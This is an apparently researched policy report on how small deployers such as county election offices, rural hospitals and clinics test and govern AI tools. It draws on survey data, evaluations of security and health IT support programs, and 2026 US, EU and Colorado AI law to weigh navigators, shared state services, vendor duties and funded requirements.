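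Hospitals were more likely to report testing their AI for accuracy and bias if they were medium-sized or large, urban, part of a hospital system, or customers of the leading supplier of electronic records. The 2023 survey found a similar pattern, with less testing at rural hospitals, at critical access hospitals, which are very small and remote, and at hospitals in deprived areas. Hospitals with less money and staff had less AI and were also less likely to check the AI they had, so the gap in safeguards isn't limited to elections.

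In 2024, 15 percent of hospitals using predictive AI also didn't know whether anyone had tested it for accuracy, and 21 percent didn't know whether anyone had tested it for bias. Most of the others had tested at least some models. At most about 3 percent said they did no accuracy testing, and at most about 5 percent said they did no bias testing. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, so if that person didn't know, frontline staff probably had no better idea how far to trust the tool.

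Everson and colleagues counted how many of the three checks each hospital did for most or all of its models. Of the hospitals using predictive models, 47 percent did all three and 33 percent did none, though some of the 33 percent may have checked a few models. Of the hospitals that did none, 28 percent were already using generative AI. Combining the study's figures implies that about 23 percent of hospitals using both predictive models and generative AI did none of the three checks for most or all of their predictive models.

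Hospitals that did more checks seemed to adopt generative AI more slowly. Among those that did all three checks, 40 percent already used it and another 40 percent planned to start within a year. Among those that did only one, 61 percent already used it. A hospital may delay because it wants to test a tool first, or because testing takes up the staff it needs to install the tool, and the survey doesn't distinguish the two.

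Size may matter less than these comparisons suggest. When Everson and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, small, rural and independent hospitals were about as likely as others to use generative AI or plan to within a year. Hospitals with Epic's records system were 22 percentage points more likely to do so than hospitals with Oracle's. Much of what reaches a hospital seems to depend on its records supplier. But the adjustment included experience with predictive AI, which small hospitals have less of, so it may hide part of the effect of size.

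That analysis covers which hospitals get AI, but not which ones check it. Hospitals using the leading records supplier were also more likely to test their models, perhaps because the supplier makes testing easier, or because hospitals that can afford the leading system can also afford testers.

In the same survey, two-thirds of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, and only 3 percent named nobody from the survey's list. Yet a third of the hospitals that Everson and colleagues examined did none of the checks consistently. Their sample included some hospitals whose models ran outside the records system, which Chang and colleagues had excluded. Even if none of those hospitals did any of the checks consistently, about a quarter of the rest didn't either. By this rough comparison, most of that quarter must have had somebody responsible for evaluation.

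Hospitals are much larger than a town clerk's office, and most have IT staff. If naming a committee there doesn't guarantee that anyone tests the tools, a policy that a clerk adapts from a template is unlikely to ensure testing on its own. But the hospital figures can't show whether written guidance made a difference. Chang and colleagues mention NIST's AI framework and a set of federal guides on using electronic records safely, and leave the effect of such frameworks on testing to future research.

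## What do evaluated programs in other fields show?

To find out whether advice or help changes what organizations do, researchers have to compare those that received it with similar ones that didn't. Some of the cleanest comparisons come from computer security, where researchers can scan thousands of websites for a flaw, tell some of the owners about it, and scan again later to see who fixed it.

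### Telling owners about a specific flaw

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, tested notifications to the owners of 4,754 German websites. The sites used Google Analytics, a visitor-tracking tool, without the setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses before Google stores them. A German court had ruled that leaving the setting off violated privacy law. The researchers chose this problem because they could detect it reliably from outside and owners could fix it easily.

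Researchers randomly divided website owners into 18 groups that got different messages and a control group that got none. The messages came by letter or email from a university law group, a university computer science group or a private individual. Some mentioned only visitors' privacy, some said the site was breaking the law, and some also mentioned the fines. Owners who hadn't fixed the privacy problem got a reminder about a month later, and the researchers scanned every site four times a day.

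After two months, 56.6 percent of the owners who were sent a message had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2 percent of the control group. Because owners were assigned at random, the messages almost certainly caused most of the 47-point difference.

Much of the effect came from making owners aware of the problem. In a survey afterward, only 13 percent of owners said they had known the setting was missing, and about a fifth hadn't known that their site used Google Analytics. Among those who fixed the problem, 38 percent did it without help, 31 percent asked an outside contractor and 13 percent passed it to a colleague.

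The experiment also required no sign-up, whereas most election officials who had heard of CISA's scanning did not sign up for it. Maass and colleagues scanned first, then wrote to people who had not asked for anything. Some recipients suspected a scam, and 19 complained, but 260 sent thanks.

Seven months after the study ended, about 95 percent of the repaired sites were still compliant. But these fixes were easy to maintain, since a setting stays on unless someone changes it, and 36 percent of the owners who complied had removed Google Analytics instead.

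### How the sender and the wording mattered

The wording made the largest difference. Before the reminders went out, 30 percent of owners had responded to the message about privacy, 43 percent to the one about the law and 50 percent to the one that also mentioned fines. By the end of the study, letters had worked better than emails (60 versus 49 percent), and the law group had done better than the computer scientists (60 versus 54 percent). The private individual's results fell between those of the two groups and weren't clearly different from either.

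The most effective combination was a letter from the law group, which got up to 76 percent of owners to act, compared with 34 percent for the least effective, an email from the computer scientists about privacy. Trust doesn't explain these differences well. Owners rated the private individual as the least trustworthy sender but acted on those messages about as often as on the others. Maass and colleagues suggest that recipients consider whether the sender could make trouble for them. In an earlier study they cite, internet providers cut off customers with infected computers until the customers cleaned them, which worked better than email.

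The share of owners who had fixed the problem rose from 41 to 57 percent after the reminder. Every reachable owner who hadn't acted got a reminder, so some of the increase may have come from late responses to the first message. But most owners who responded to the first message did so within 10 days, so late responses are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

The researchers mistakenly sent the reminder about fines to every owner who had received a letter from the law group, including those whose first letter hadn't mentioned fines. Among the latter, about 30 percent then fixed the problem, compared with 45 percent of owners whose first letter had mentioned fines. Some owners may have recognized the letterhead and not read the second letter closely. The comparison was unplanned, and the groups had already lost different numbers of willing owners, so it is only weak evidence for stating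 the consequences in the first letter.

A county office might respond less strongly than these website owners did. Maass and colleagues left out public bodies because the fines didn't apply to them, so the wording that worked best on businesses couldn't be used on a German town hall. The message also had an unusual advantage, because German website owners had heard in the news that competitors might send them legal warnings with a bill attached.

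The result does hold for security flaws that have no obvious fine. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) describes an experiment with roughly 1,100 letters and emails about flaws such as a page that reveals a server's settings. Within a month, about half of the owners who got a message had fixed everything, compared with 4.3 percent of those who heard nothing. Letters again did better than emails. Describing how an attacker could use the flaw didn't help overall, since 45 percent of owners responded to messages with that description and 52 percent to plainer ones. The description seemed to help for some types of flaw, but the samples were small.

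Working through an intermediary can be more effective than writing to the owner. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) deals with a flaw in name servers, the computers that match web addresses to the right machines, that could let an outsider change the records and redirect visitors. Earlier researchers had written to the owners of affected domains, and few had responded. Going through intermediaries got 54 percent of the name servers fixed, which protected 98 percent of the affected domains. One server can hold the records of many customers, so a single repair at a hosting company can protect people who never hear about the problem. The study had no control group, however, and in another study warnings passed through national computer emergency teams did worse than direct messages. An intermediary that can make the repair itself is probably more useful than one that can only forward an email.

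These messages are cheap to send. Maass and colleagues spent about €5,000 on postage for 2,660 owners, just under €2 each. If letters gained 11 percentage points over email, the postage was about €17 for each additional site fixed. Staff time would add to this, because the researchers looked up the addresses by hand and answered hundreds of questions. They also built a free tool that let owners check their own sites. Nearly half of the owners used it, though an earlier experiment found that offering such a tool made little difference to how many people fixed their systems.

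### Hands-on help for small medical practices

Moving a doctor's office from paper to electronic records can disrupt its work for months. In 2007 fewer than 4 percent of US office-based physicians had fully functional electronic records. In 2009 Congress offered doctors money to adopt them. A doctor who used certified records in the required ways, known as "meaningful use," could receive up to $44,000 from Medicare over five years or $63,750 from Medicaid over six.

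The government expected small practices to need more than money, so it paid 60 local organizations, called Regional Extension Centers, to help them choose a product, deal with the vendor, reorganize their work, train staff and protect patients' data. American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016) describes advisers who contacted most practices at least every two weeks, often in person. The centers preferred to hire people local doctors already knew.

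Much of a center's funding depended on results. Each center received a basic grant for two years, and then up to $5,000 for each doctor or other provider, paid in stages as the provider enrolled, installed a system and reached meaningful use. A center that only held workshops would have earned little. This was hard on new organizations, which had to recruit practices before the money came in, and some took out bank loans.

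The program reached a large share of the practices it was meant for. *The Health IT Regional Extension Center Program*, by Lynch, Kendall and colleagues, reports that it had enrolled 133,922 primary care providers in nearly 30,000 practices by June 2013. That was 44 percent of primary care providers nationwide and 52 percent of those in rural areas. A far smaller share of local election offices joined CISA's scanning, though CISA had no $44,000 payment to offer them. Lynch and colleagues worked for the agency that ran the program, and their figures have no comparison group.

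Their breakdown by type of practice shows a difference between installing a system and using it fully.

| Setting | Providers using electronic records | Providers who reached meaningful use |
|---|---|---|
| Small primary care practices | 84% | 52% |
| Groups of practices | 90% | 58% |
| Federally funded community health centers | 92% | 38% |
| Small rural hospitals and clinics | 82% | 37% |

Community health centers were the most likely to have electronic records but were far behind small practices in meeting the requirements for using them, a gap that counting installed systems would not have shown. Some of the gap may be due to delays in the Medicaid payments, which mattered most to centers with many low-income patients.

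To estimate the effect of the help, American Institutes for Research matched participating physicians with similar nonparticipants and surveyed both groups in 2014. About half of the 4,638 physicians replied. Among those without electronic records before the program, 89 percent of participants had adopted them, compared with 58 percent of nonparticipants. Sixty-eight percent of participants had received a meaningful use payment, compared with 12 percent of nonparticipants.

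These gaps probably overstate the effect. In 2009, before the centers opened, 35 percent of participants already used electronic records, compared with 21 percent of nonparticipants. Physicians who wanted the federal payments also had a reason to enroll, and those who didn't want electronic records had no use for a center. The evaluators matched physicians on observable characteristics and got consistent results when they tested their assumptions, but they couldn't find out why nonparticipants stayed away.

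The measured effect may also be too small because part of the comparison group may have received the same help. Only 46 percent of participants remembered getting help from an extension center, and 25 percent of nonparticipants said they had received some. Many centers went by other names or worked through subcontractors, and anyone could attend some of their workshops.

Participants didn't find the change easier than nonparticipants did. About half of each group found it difficult to reorganize their work or train staff, and 16 percent of participants had trouble protecting patients' data, compared with 9 percent of nonparticipants. The centers may have attracted struggling practices, or installing a system may have been hard with or without help. The security figure is the most relevant to AI, because a program can get many more organizations to adopt a technology without making them more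 comfortable with its risks.

The $720 million program cost about $5,400 per enrolled provider, or $24,000 per practice. Over the four years of the grants, that is $6,000 per practice per year, somewhat less than the roughly $10,300 per office that Illinois paid for its navigators in one year. Even if the help caused the whole 31-point gap in adoption, the program spent at least $17,000 for each additional provider who adopted electronic records, because some enrolled providers already had them. That figure excludes the federal payments to doctors and any benefit to providers who needed help only with using their systems.

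Two-thirds of the centers charged nothing. Louisiana's center charged a one-doctor practice $500 if it had electronic records and $1,250 if it didn't. Some centers thought a fee showed commitment, but four of the 17 that the evaluators studied in depth dropped theirs because it made practices harder to enroll.

The grants had ended by January 2016, and nobody seems to have measured what participating practices did afterward. Only 22 centers had found money to continue. Their staff expected many practices to stop at the first stage of meaningful use, because later stages were harder and the practices wouldn't pay for advice. The practices probably kept their electronic records systems, since returning to paper is hard. In 2017, 93 percent of small rural hospitals had certified systems, compared with 99 percent of large ones. That is consistent with a lasting change, although hospitals had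 their own incentive payments.

### A certificate that has to be renewed

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme puts more of the work on the organization. It covers five areas of basic protection, such as security updates and control over who can log in. For the basic certificate, an organization assesses itself and an assessor verifies the answers, while for Cyber Essentials Plus a tester examines its systems. Certificates last one year, according to the UK's technology department, DSIT. The scheme is unusual in requiring annual renewal, so an organization can't keep its certificate based on work it did several years ago.

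Most small UK firms don't have a Cyber Essentials certificate. The *Cyber Essentials brochure* from the National Cyber Security Centre, which oversees the scheme, lists 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates for the year to March 2025. The UK has well over a million businesses with employees, so even if every certificate had gone to a different business, fewer than 5 percent would have been covered ten years after the scheme began. The total had grown by 19 percent in a year, and at that rate it would double about every four years.

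DSIT's impact evaluation included a survey of 606 respondents. Computer Weekly reported that organizations with a Cyber Essentials certificate rated their concern about a cyberattack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that had never had one. PKF Francis Clark's *Government's Cyber Essentials survey* (2025) reports that 85 percent of users said the scheme had raised security awareness in their organization and 88 percent felt better equipped to manage the risks.

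DSIT interprets the greater concern as greater awareness, but concern could equally be why those organizations applied, since a firm that isn't worried about attacks has little reason to pay for a certificate. The answers also measure how people feel about their security. Holding a certificate is better evidence of implementation, but an organization that already had all five protections could get one without changing anything.

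Insurance records come closer to measuring harm. According to the UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, organizations with the certificate were 92 percent less likely to make a claim than those without it. Firms chose whether to be certified, and careful firms probably make fewer claims with or without a certificate, so the difference doesn't prove that the scheme works, although the speaker took it as proof. Selection may not explain all of such a large difference, but the comparison doesn't show how much a reluctant firm would gain from certification.

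A requirement from a business partner can reach reluctant firms. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports that one of the UK's largest wealth management companies asked the more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents fell by around 80 percent. This is the scheme's own case study and has no comparison group, but the request went to the whole network, so the result depends less on which firms were keen to take part. Like Ohio's orders to its election boards, the request came from an organization with the power to require compliance.

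Small organizations can also get practical advice through the Cyber Advisor scheme, which the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* overview describes as cost-effective support for putting the protections in place. The government has also paid for hands-on help for small charities and legal aid providers, but it seems to have published no evaluation of the results. An evaluation would be useful because these are the organizations most like a town clerk's office.

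### Help for clinics that adopt AI

The program closest to the needs of small AI deployers is the Health AI Partnership's Practice Network, which began in 2024 with money from philanthropists. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes its "hub-and-spoke" design, in which experienced organizations (the hubs) advise less experienced ones (the spokes). The first spokes were four community health centers, in California, Arizona, Texas and Minnesota, and a community hospital in North Carolina.

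Each site chose an AI product to use. Two picked tools that write notes from patient conversations, two picked products from their records supplier, and one picked a medical device. Experts then offered monthly sessions on good practice, a series for clinics that serve low-income patients, and office hours. Their advice covers choosing a product, testing it on local patients and monitoring it afterward, including the checks that many hospitals skip, but clinics still need staff to act on it. Gulamali and colleagues recommend a team with skills in project management, IT, data analysis and clinical work, plus a senior executive, and suggest that outside organizations supply whatever is missing.

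An independent evaluation was under way in October 2025 but had no findings yet. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (2026), which helps run the partnership, reported in July 2026 that it was exploring next steps with North Carolina, but gave no results for the first five sites.

The early signs are mixed. The Arizona center, North Country HealthCare, struggled to put AI into use, according to Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’*. A frustrated member of the project there said of new AI tools, "we can't even adopt any of this stuff." If the advice leads a clinic to reject a tool it can't test, that could be good for safety, even though it would look like failure in a count of adoptions. Gulamali and colleagues similarly ask evaluators to measure safe and effective use, not just adoption.

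Their case for expanding the model relies on the extension centers and on federal telehealth centers, and it is weaker than they suggest. They take the 89 and 58 percent adoption figures to show that payments alone weren't enough, but they don't allow for the participants' head start. They also cite the rise in the share of physicians in practices offering telehealth, from 25 percent in 2018 to 74 percent in 2022. The pandemic and looser Medicare payment rules came in the same period and would surely have raised that share even without support centers.

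Canada has evaluated a much larger AI program. Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health organization, has introduced AI scribes into primary care to draft clinicians' notes. According to its *Benefits Evaluation Reports*, a research institute at Women's College Hospital independently studied the program for six months and found less paperwork and quicker notes.

*Infoway's National AI Scribe Program Results Are In* gives more detail, though its publisher, Empathia AI, sells an AI scribe. Monthly visits in which clinicians used a scribe rose from about 245,000 in June 2025 to more than 1.2 million in February 2026. Nearly 70 percent of clinicians reported less administrative work, and clinicians estimated that they saved 1.1 hours a week during working hours. A chart review found that notes became modestly more complete.

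Sign-up and use clearly grew, perhaps partly because more clinicians joined. But a complete note can still contain something the patient never said, and these results don't show how often clinicians corrected the drafts or whether clinics had rules for using them. A clinician who saves an hour a week may have more time to check the drafts, or may be saving the hour by checking less. The evaluation is good evidence that a national program can spread an AI tool through small clinics quickly, but it has little bearing on whether they use it safely.

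### Which kinds of support changed what organizations did?

| Support | Comparison | What changed | After the support ended | Cost per organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or email about a specific flaw | Random control group | 57% fixed it, against 9% | About 95% of fixes remained after seven months | Just under €2 in postage for a letter |
| Regional Extension Centers | Matched physicians | 89% adopted electronic records, against 58% | No follow-up of the practices | About $24,000 |
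| Cyber Essentials | Certified and uncertified organizations | More reported awareness and fewer insurance claims | Certificates expire after a year | No published figure found |
| Canada's AI scribe program | Mostly before and after | More use of AI and less paperwork | No follow-up yet | No published figure found |
| Health AI Partnership | Evaluation not yet published | Not known | Not known | No published figure found |

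The messages and the extension centers have the best evidence of improving implementation. They have little in common except that both dealt with the organization's own situation, which general frameworks don't do. The messages named the owner's website and the exact problem, and the centers' advisers worked on one practice's system at a time.

Knowing about a problem was often not enough to get people to fix it. In an earlier experiment that Maass and colleagues cite, 46 percent of recipients already knew about their security flaw before anyone wrote to them, but only 16 percent had tried to fix it. Among the owners in Maass and colleagues' own survey who hadn't added the missing setting, about as many said they didn't know how to add it as said they hadn't known about it. The Cyber Essentials survey mostly provides evidence of awareness.

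For what it cost to help one medical practice, a government could post more than 10,000 letters. Letters are better value for a problem that a scan can detect and an owner can fix in an afternoon, but they can't reorganize a clinic's work or train its staff. Some AI risks are also simple to fix, such as an account that lets a supplier keep patients' data. But someone outside the office would still have to find the problem, and an AI account's privacy settings, unlike a website's, usually aren't visible from the internet.

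There is least evidence on upkeep. None of these evaluations tracked whether people kept up a daily task, such as checking an AI system's output, after the help ended.

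## How could AI safety guidance reach small deployers, and who should do the work?

Lessons from election security apply to AI only where the two jobs are alike, as they are in some ways. A clerk with no time to read a security framework has no time to read an AI guide either, and in both cases the work that every office must do, whatever its size, is hardest on the smallest ones. Many local governments have fewer than five employees dedicated to security, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), and few of those people probably have much time left for AI. Offices also depend on products they can't repair, whether voting machines or AI assistants.

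### Where AI differs from cybersecurity

Compliance is easier to count when a requirement is clear-cut, such as turning on a second login step. Ohio could count the boards that had complied with its first order because most of the order's requirements were of this kind. A state could just as easily count compliance with some AI advice, such as using a workplace account for sensitive records. Compliance with advice to check a chatbot's answers is harder to count because someone has to decide how many answers to check, how often, and how many errors are too many.

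Unlike a software update, which fixes the same flaw on every computer that needs it, an AI tool can do well in general and badly in one place, as Epic's sepsis model did when outsiders tested it. Someone therefore has to test the tool on the office's own questions or records.

Most misuse of AI also can't be seen from outside. No scan can find a clerk who pastes voters' birth dates into a chatbot, so letters like those sent to German website owners could address only a small part of the problem. A chatbot on a public website is an exception, since anyone can ask it questions and check the answers.

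Finally, an office has to decide to move to a .gov address, but an AI feature can arrive in an update to its email program. The office may never discuss whether to use the feature, and its list of approved tools can go out of date even if it buys nothing new.

AI can do some of the checking itself. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security began a pilot in which state and local governments use OpenAI's technology to find security weaknesses and decide which to fix first. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) describes the participants' security teams as often short of staff and resources. A ranked list would suit such a team much better than a stream of alerts. The pilot has no published results yet, and OpenAI has a product to sell, so an outside evaluation would be useful.

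### Send someone to help

An AI navigator would visit an office, find out which tools its staff use, change risky settings, help write a short policy, and test anything the public relies on. Visits suit AI because the risk depends largely on what an office does with a tool. The extension centers' results with electronic records also support this approach. A visitor can find problems that nobody in the office would have reported, such as an AI feature that came with an update.

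Navigators are hard to fund and to find. The Brennan Center estimates that security navigators would cost about $16,000 per election jurisdiction a year, and people who understand both AI and small-town government are surely harder to hire than people who can install a firewall. The federal government also seems to be moving away from specialist advisers. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* that CISA's acting chief wanted "people that can pivot from day to day."

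Supporters can reply that most of this work doesn't need an AI expert. Someone who knows elections can follow a written test plan, and a state that already employs security navigators could add AI to their visits. If an Illinois pair works a combined 3,600 hours a year, each of its 27 offices can get about 130 hours, including travel and paperwork. That is far more than a small office has for security on its own, though time spent on AI would leave less for firewalls and backups.

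Hands-on help still has some support in Washington. In October 2026 the White House announced Project Lifeline 250, which will offer free cybersecurity assistance to South Carolina hospitals. *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes it as an extension of a program that connected Texas water systems to industry help. The project deals with cybersecurity, so it won't help hospitals check whether their AI tools are accurate, and companies can withdraw their help when they lose interest.

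### Do the work once for many offices

A state or regional service could choose the tools, negotiate the contract, run the tests and answer clerks' questions, which would help the smallest offices most. Ohio's EVA assistant already works this way for election rules. Georgia has hired a startup, Darwin AI, to build statewide AI "guardrails" (Rueter, 2026, *Georgia Will Build Statewide AI ‘Guardrails’ With Darwin*). If Georgia's counties can use them, a clerk would get working restrictions without selecting or configuring a product.

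But the states are short of people too. They are quickly creating senior AI jobs, many of them without enough staff, money or authority, according to a National Association of State Chief Information Officers survey described in StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). A state AI officer with no budget can do little more than publish templates, which small offices already have. Pooling also spreads mistakes, because a wrong filing deadline in a state service reaches every county at once.

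A mistake in a shared tool is easier to catch and correct than separate mistakes in 88 counties' different tools, where hardly anyone would be looking for them. Many more people will see the shared mistake, and one correction fixes it everywhere. This holds only if somebody at the state reads the complaints. A state with too few staff should pool fewer things, perhaps one approved account and one tested chatbot, rather than leave the work to counties that have even less staff.

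### Make vendors responsible

A vendor can protect every customer with one change, as voting machine manufacturers do when they get a new machine through testing. The case for having vendors do this work is stronger with AI, because the vendor is often the only party that knows a new feature is about to appear. It could leave the feature off until a customer turns it on, keep customers' data out of training, limit a public chatbot to official pages, and warn customers before it changes the underlying model. Contracts could make these commitments enforceable.

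A vendor doesn't know, however, that a county has moved its polling place from the school to the fire station. Vendors also have a commercial reason to turn new features on, and a three-person office can't bargain with a large software company. Vendors can avoid responsibility by describing a product's intended use narrowly. For example, Colorado's new law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires developers to document a product's limits and risks, but only if it is sold or set up to influence important decisions such as hiring. The act also doesn't hold developers liable for discrimination that results from a use they didn't intend or advertise. A small firm that adapts a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants could get no documentation and carry the liability alone.

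Small buyers could gain bargaining power by buying together through a state contract, and lawmakers can ban the worst contract terms. The Colorado act voids clauses that make one party pay for the other's unlawful discrimination. The law firm DLA Piper finds that this year's amendments to the EU's AI Act make contractual relationships along the AI supply chain more explicit. These measures divide responsibility more fairly, but someone still has to check the local facts.

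### Require basic steps and pay for them

Some offices will turn down free help however good it is, but Ohio's record suggests that a funded order can reach nearly all of them. An order can also reach organizations that have assigned the job but not done it, as seems to happen in many hospitals with an AI committee.

A list of AI requirements is harder to write than a list of security requirements, because legislators would have to define an adequate test for a technology that changes every few months. An office with no time could meet the requirement by just filing a form, or might give up a useful tool to avoid the paperwork.

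A short list avoids most of this. It could require an office to keep an inventory of its AI tools, use an approved account for sensitive data, record the tests it ran before offering a tool to the public, and name a person to receive reports of errors. An auditor could check all of these, but couldn't easily judge from a test record whether the test was any good.

Funding matters at least as much as the list. Giving $5,000 a year to each of the 10,300 election jurisdictions would cost $51.5 million, slightly more than Congress provided for all election security grants in 2026. Each office could then hire a contractor for 50 hours a year at $100 an hour. States could probably cut the cost by offering the services directly, as Ohio did with its network sensors.

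### What the US federal government had set up by late 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing center for AI, the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Seven months later, Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters that the proposal was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The center seems not to have launched by early December 2026. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing center, had argued from the start for using existing centers, in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

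The administration has since focused on Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. President Trump ordered it in June, and the government announced its launch in July as a way for AI developers and essential services to share information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy* notes that it resembles the proposed AI-ISAC. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises for the program were overblown but saw some value in helping organizations decide what to patch first.

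A small office might benefit from this if its suppliers fix their products faster. But the clearinghouse handles flaws that attackers could exploit, so nobody would report an AI tool there for giving a voter the wrong deadline.

The same June order directed federal agencies to make AI security tools easier to get for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It puts no new requirements on counties, and NACo's *White House Signs Executive Order on Increased Cybersecurity Defense for AI* says access to the tools "could" follow. CISA, which would have to provide much of that access, was missing from public discussions of the president's AI task force in the fall. Experts said the task force might struggle to work with operators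 of essential services without CISA (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

Small offices have gained little from the federal standards bodies either. NIST's AI framework and generative AI profile are still its main guidance for organizations that use AI. NIST wrote a quick-start guide for small businesses when it revised its cybersecurity framework in 2024, but a similar guide to its AI framework is hard to find. CAISI works mostly with the companies that develop the most capable models.

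### Laws aimed at developers, and Europe's help for small firms

The best-known state AI laws also concern those companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of frontier models, which New York defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A proposed successor would let New York's regulators examine model development more closely, require independent audits and possibly limit developers' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). These measures may lead to safer products, but they don't assign duties to the clerks and clinics that use them or offer them help.

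The EU's AI Act covers organizations that use AI, with its strictest rules reserved for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In June 2026 the European Parliament (2026) voted 423 to 57 to postpone those rules for stand-alone systems until December 2, 2027, so that standards and support would be ready first. ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, argues in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that the high-risk obligations were disproportionate and that the amendments to the Act address only some of its members' concerns.

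The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Small and medium-sized firms already had simpler documentation forms, lower caps on fines and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that somewhat larger companies now get the same treatment. Apart from the lower fines, these measures mostly help firms that build or sell AI, since a ten-person firm that buys a finished product has no technical documentation to simplify.

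A small deployer's clearest everyday duty is to support the AI literacy of its staff, taking into account what they already know. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the revised wording, which IAPP considers softer than the original. A short course could presumably satisfy this duty and would raise awareness, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had tested the product.

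### What Colorado expects of a small deployer

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before enforcing it. The old law required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk-management programs and assess the systems' impact, though it excused many with fewer than 50 employees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that legislators replaced those duties with notices and rights for the people affected. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, and has no size threshold. Whether it covers a firm depends on the decision the firm uses AI to make.

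A landlord with two employees who uses software to score rental applications must post a notice that the software plays a part, give rejected applicants a plain-language explanation within 30 days, and keep records for three years. Rejected applicants can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and not simply accept the software's score. In a firm of three, the reviewer is probably the landlord who made the original decision.

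Small firms have some protection. They owe the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," a phrase the act doesn't define. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give them 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The act gives them no money. Its only appropriation is $46,190 for the attorney general's department, enough for one person working two days a week.

The rules were still in draft in October 2026, less than three months before the start date. The attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that this statement was not binding and that the state had not estimated the cost of compliance. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least 12 months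 after the final rules, or staged deadlines. Consumer groups including EPIC pressed for stronger rules.

The Chamber represents large companies as well as small ones, but its point about timing is fair in the case of small deployers. A company with lawyers can prepare using draft rules, while a landlord with two employees will probably hear of the rules after they take effect.

The law could also start late or not at all. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the original act, and in the spring a court barred enforcement of that act or any replacement until after the judge rules on xAI's request to block it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that in July the administration cited the repealed Colorado law in a proposal directed at state AI laws. A small deployer has little reason to spend money on a requirement that may disappear.

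### One chatbot for a three-person county office

Suppose a county office with three employees wants a chatbot on its website to answer voters' questions about registration deadlines, identification, mail ballots and polling places. This is realistic, since cities are already connecting their chatbots to map data so that residents can ask about locations (Quinlan, 2026, *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension*). Outside election periods, one employee spends about 10 hours a week on elections. In the earlier example, an official like this could spare 40 hours a year for security.

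Before the launch, someone has to ask the chatbot questions and compare its answers with the official rules. If the tester asks 100 typical questions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. (By a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, the rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence.) If voters ask 2,000 questions before an election, up to 60 answers could be wrong. Testing 300 questions without an error lowers the limit to 1 percent, or 20 wrong answers. Checking 300 answers at three minutes each takes 15 hours, more than a third of the employee's 40 hours. The test has to be repeated when the vendor changes the model or the legislature changes the rules.

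After the launch, someone has to watch for errors. If the employee reads 20 of the chatbot's answers each month and 8 percent of all answers are wrong, the sample will include at least one mistake about four times in five. If 1 percent are wrong, that chance falls to about one in five, so a small sample will usually miss rare errors.

A second AI model could do much of this work by writing the questions, comparing the answers with the state's website and passing on only the disagreements. That might cut the time from 15 hours to one or two. It wouldn't catch an error on the website itself, because both models would treat the wrong page as correct.

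The table follows the chatbot through each of the four approaches.

| Approach | Who tests the answers | Who pays | Who notices errors | What is left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | The navigator and the employee together | The state pays the navigator, and the county pays for the chatbot | The employee, from samples and complaints | Checks between visits |
| Shared state service | State staff, with a few local questions from each county | The state | State staff, from questions across all counties | Local changes that a county forgets to report |
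| Vendor responsibility | The vendor, but only for general behavior | The county, through the price | The vendor spots breakdowns, and voters spot wrong facts | Checking local facts |
| Legal requirement with money | Whoever the county assigns or hires | The state or Congress, through a grant | The person named to receive reports | Making sure the test was a good one |

Navigators could easily fit in the 15 hours of testing, since an Illinois-style program could give each office about 130 hours. But two navigators covering 27 counties can't monitor 27 chatbots in the week before an election, when voters ask the most questions and wrong answers do the most harm.

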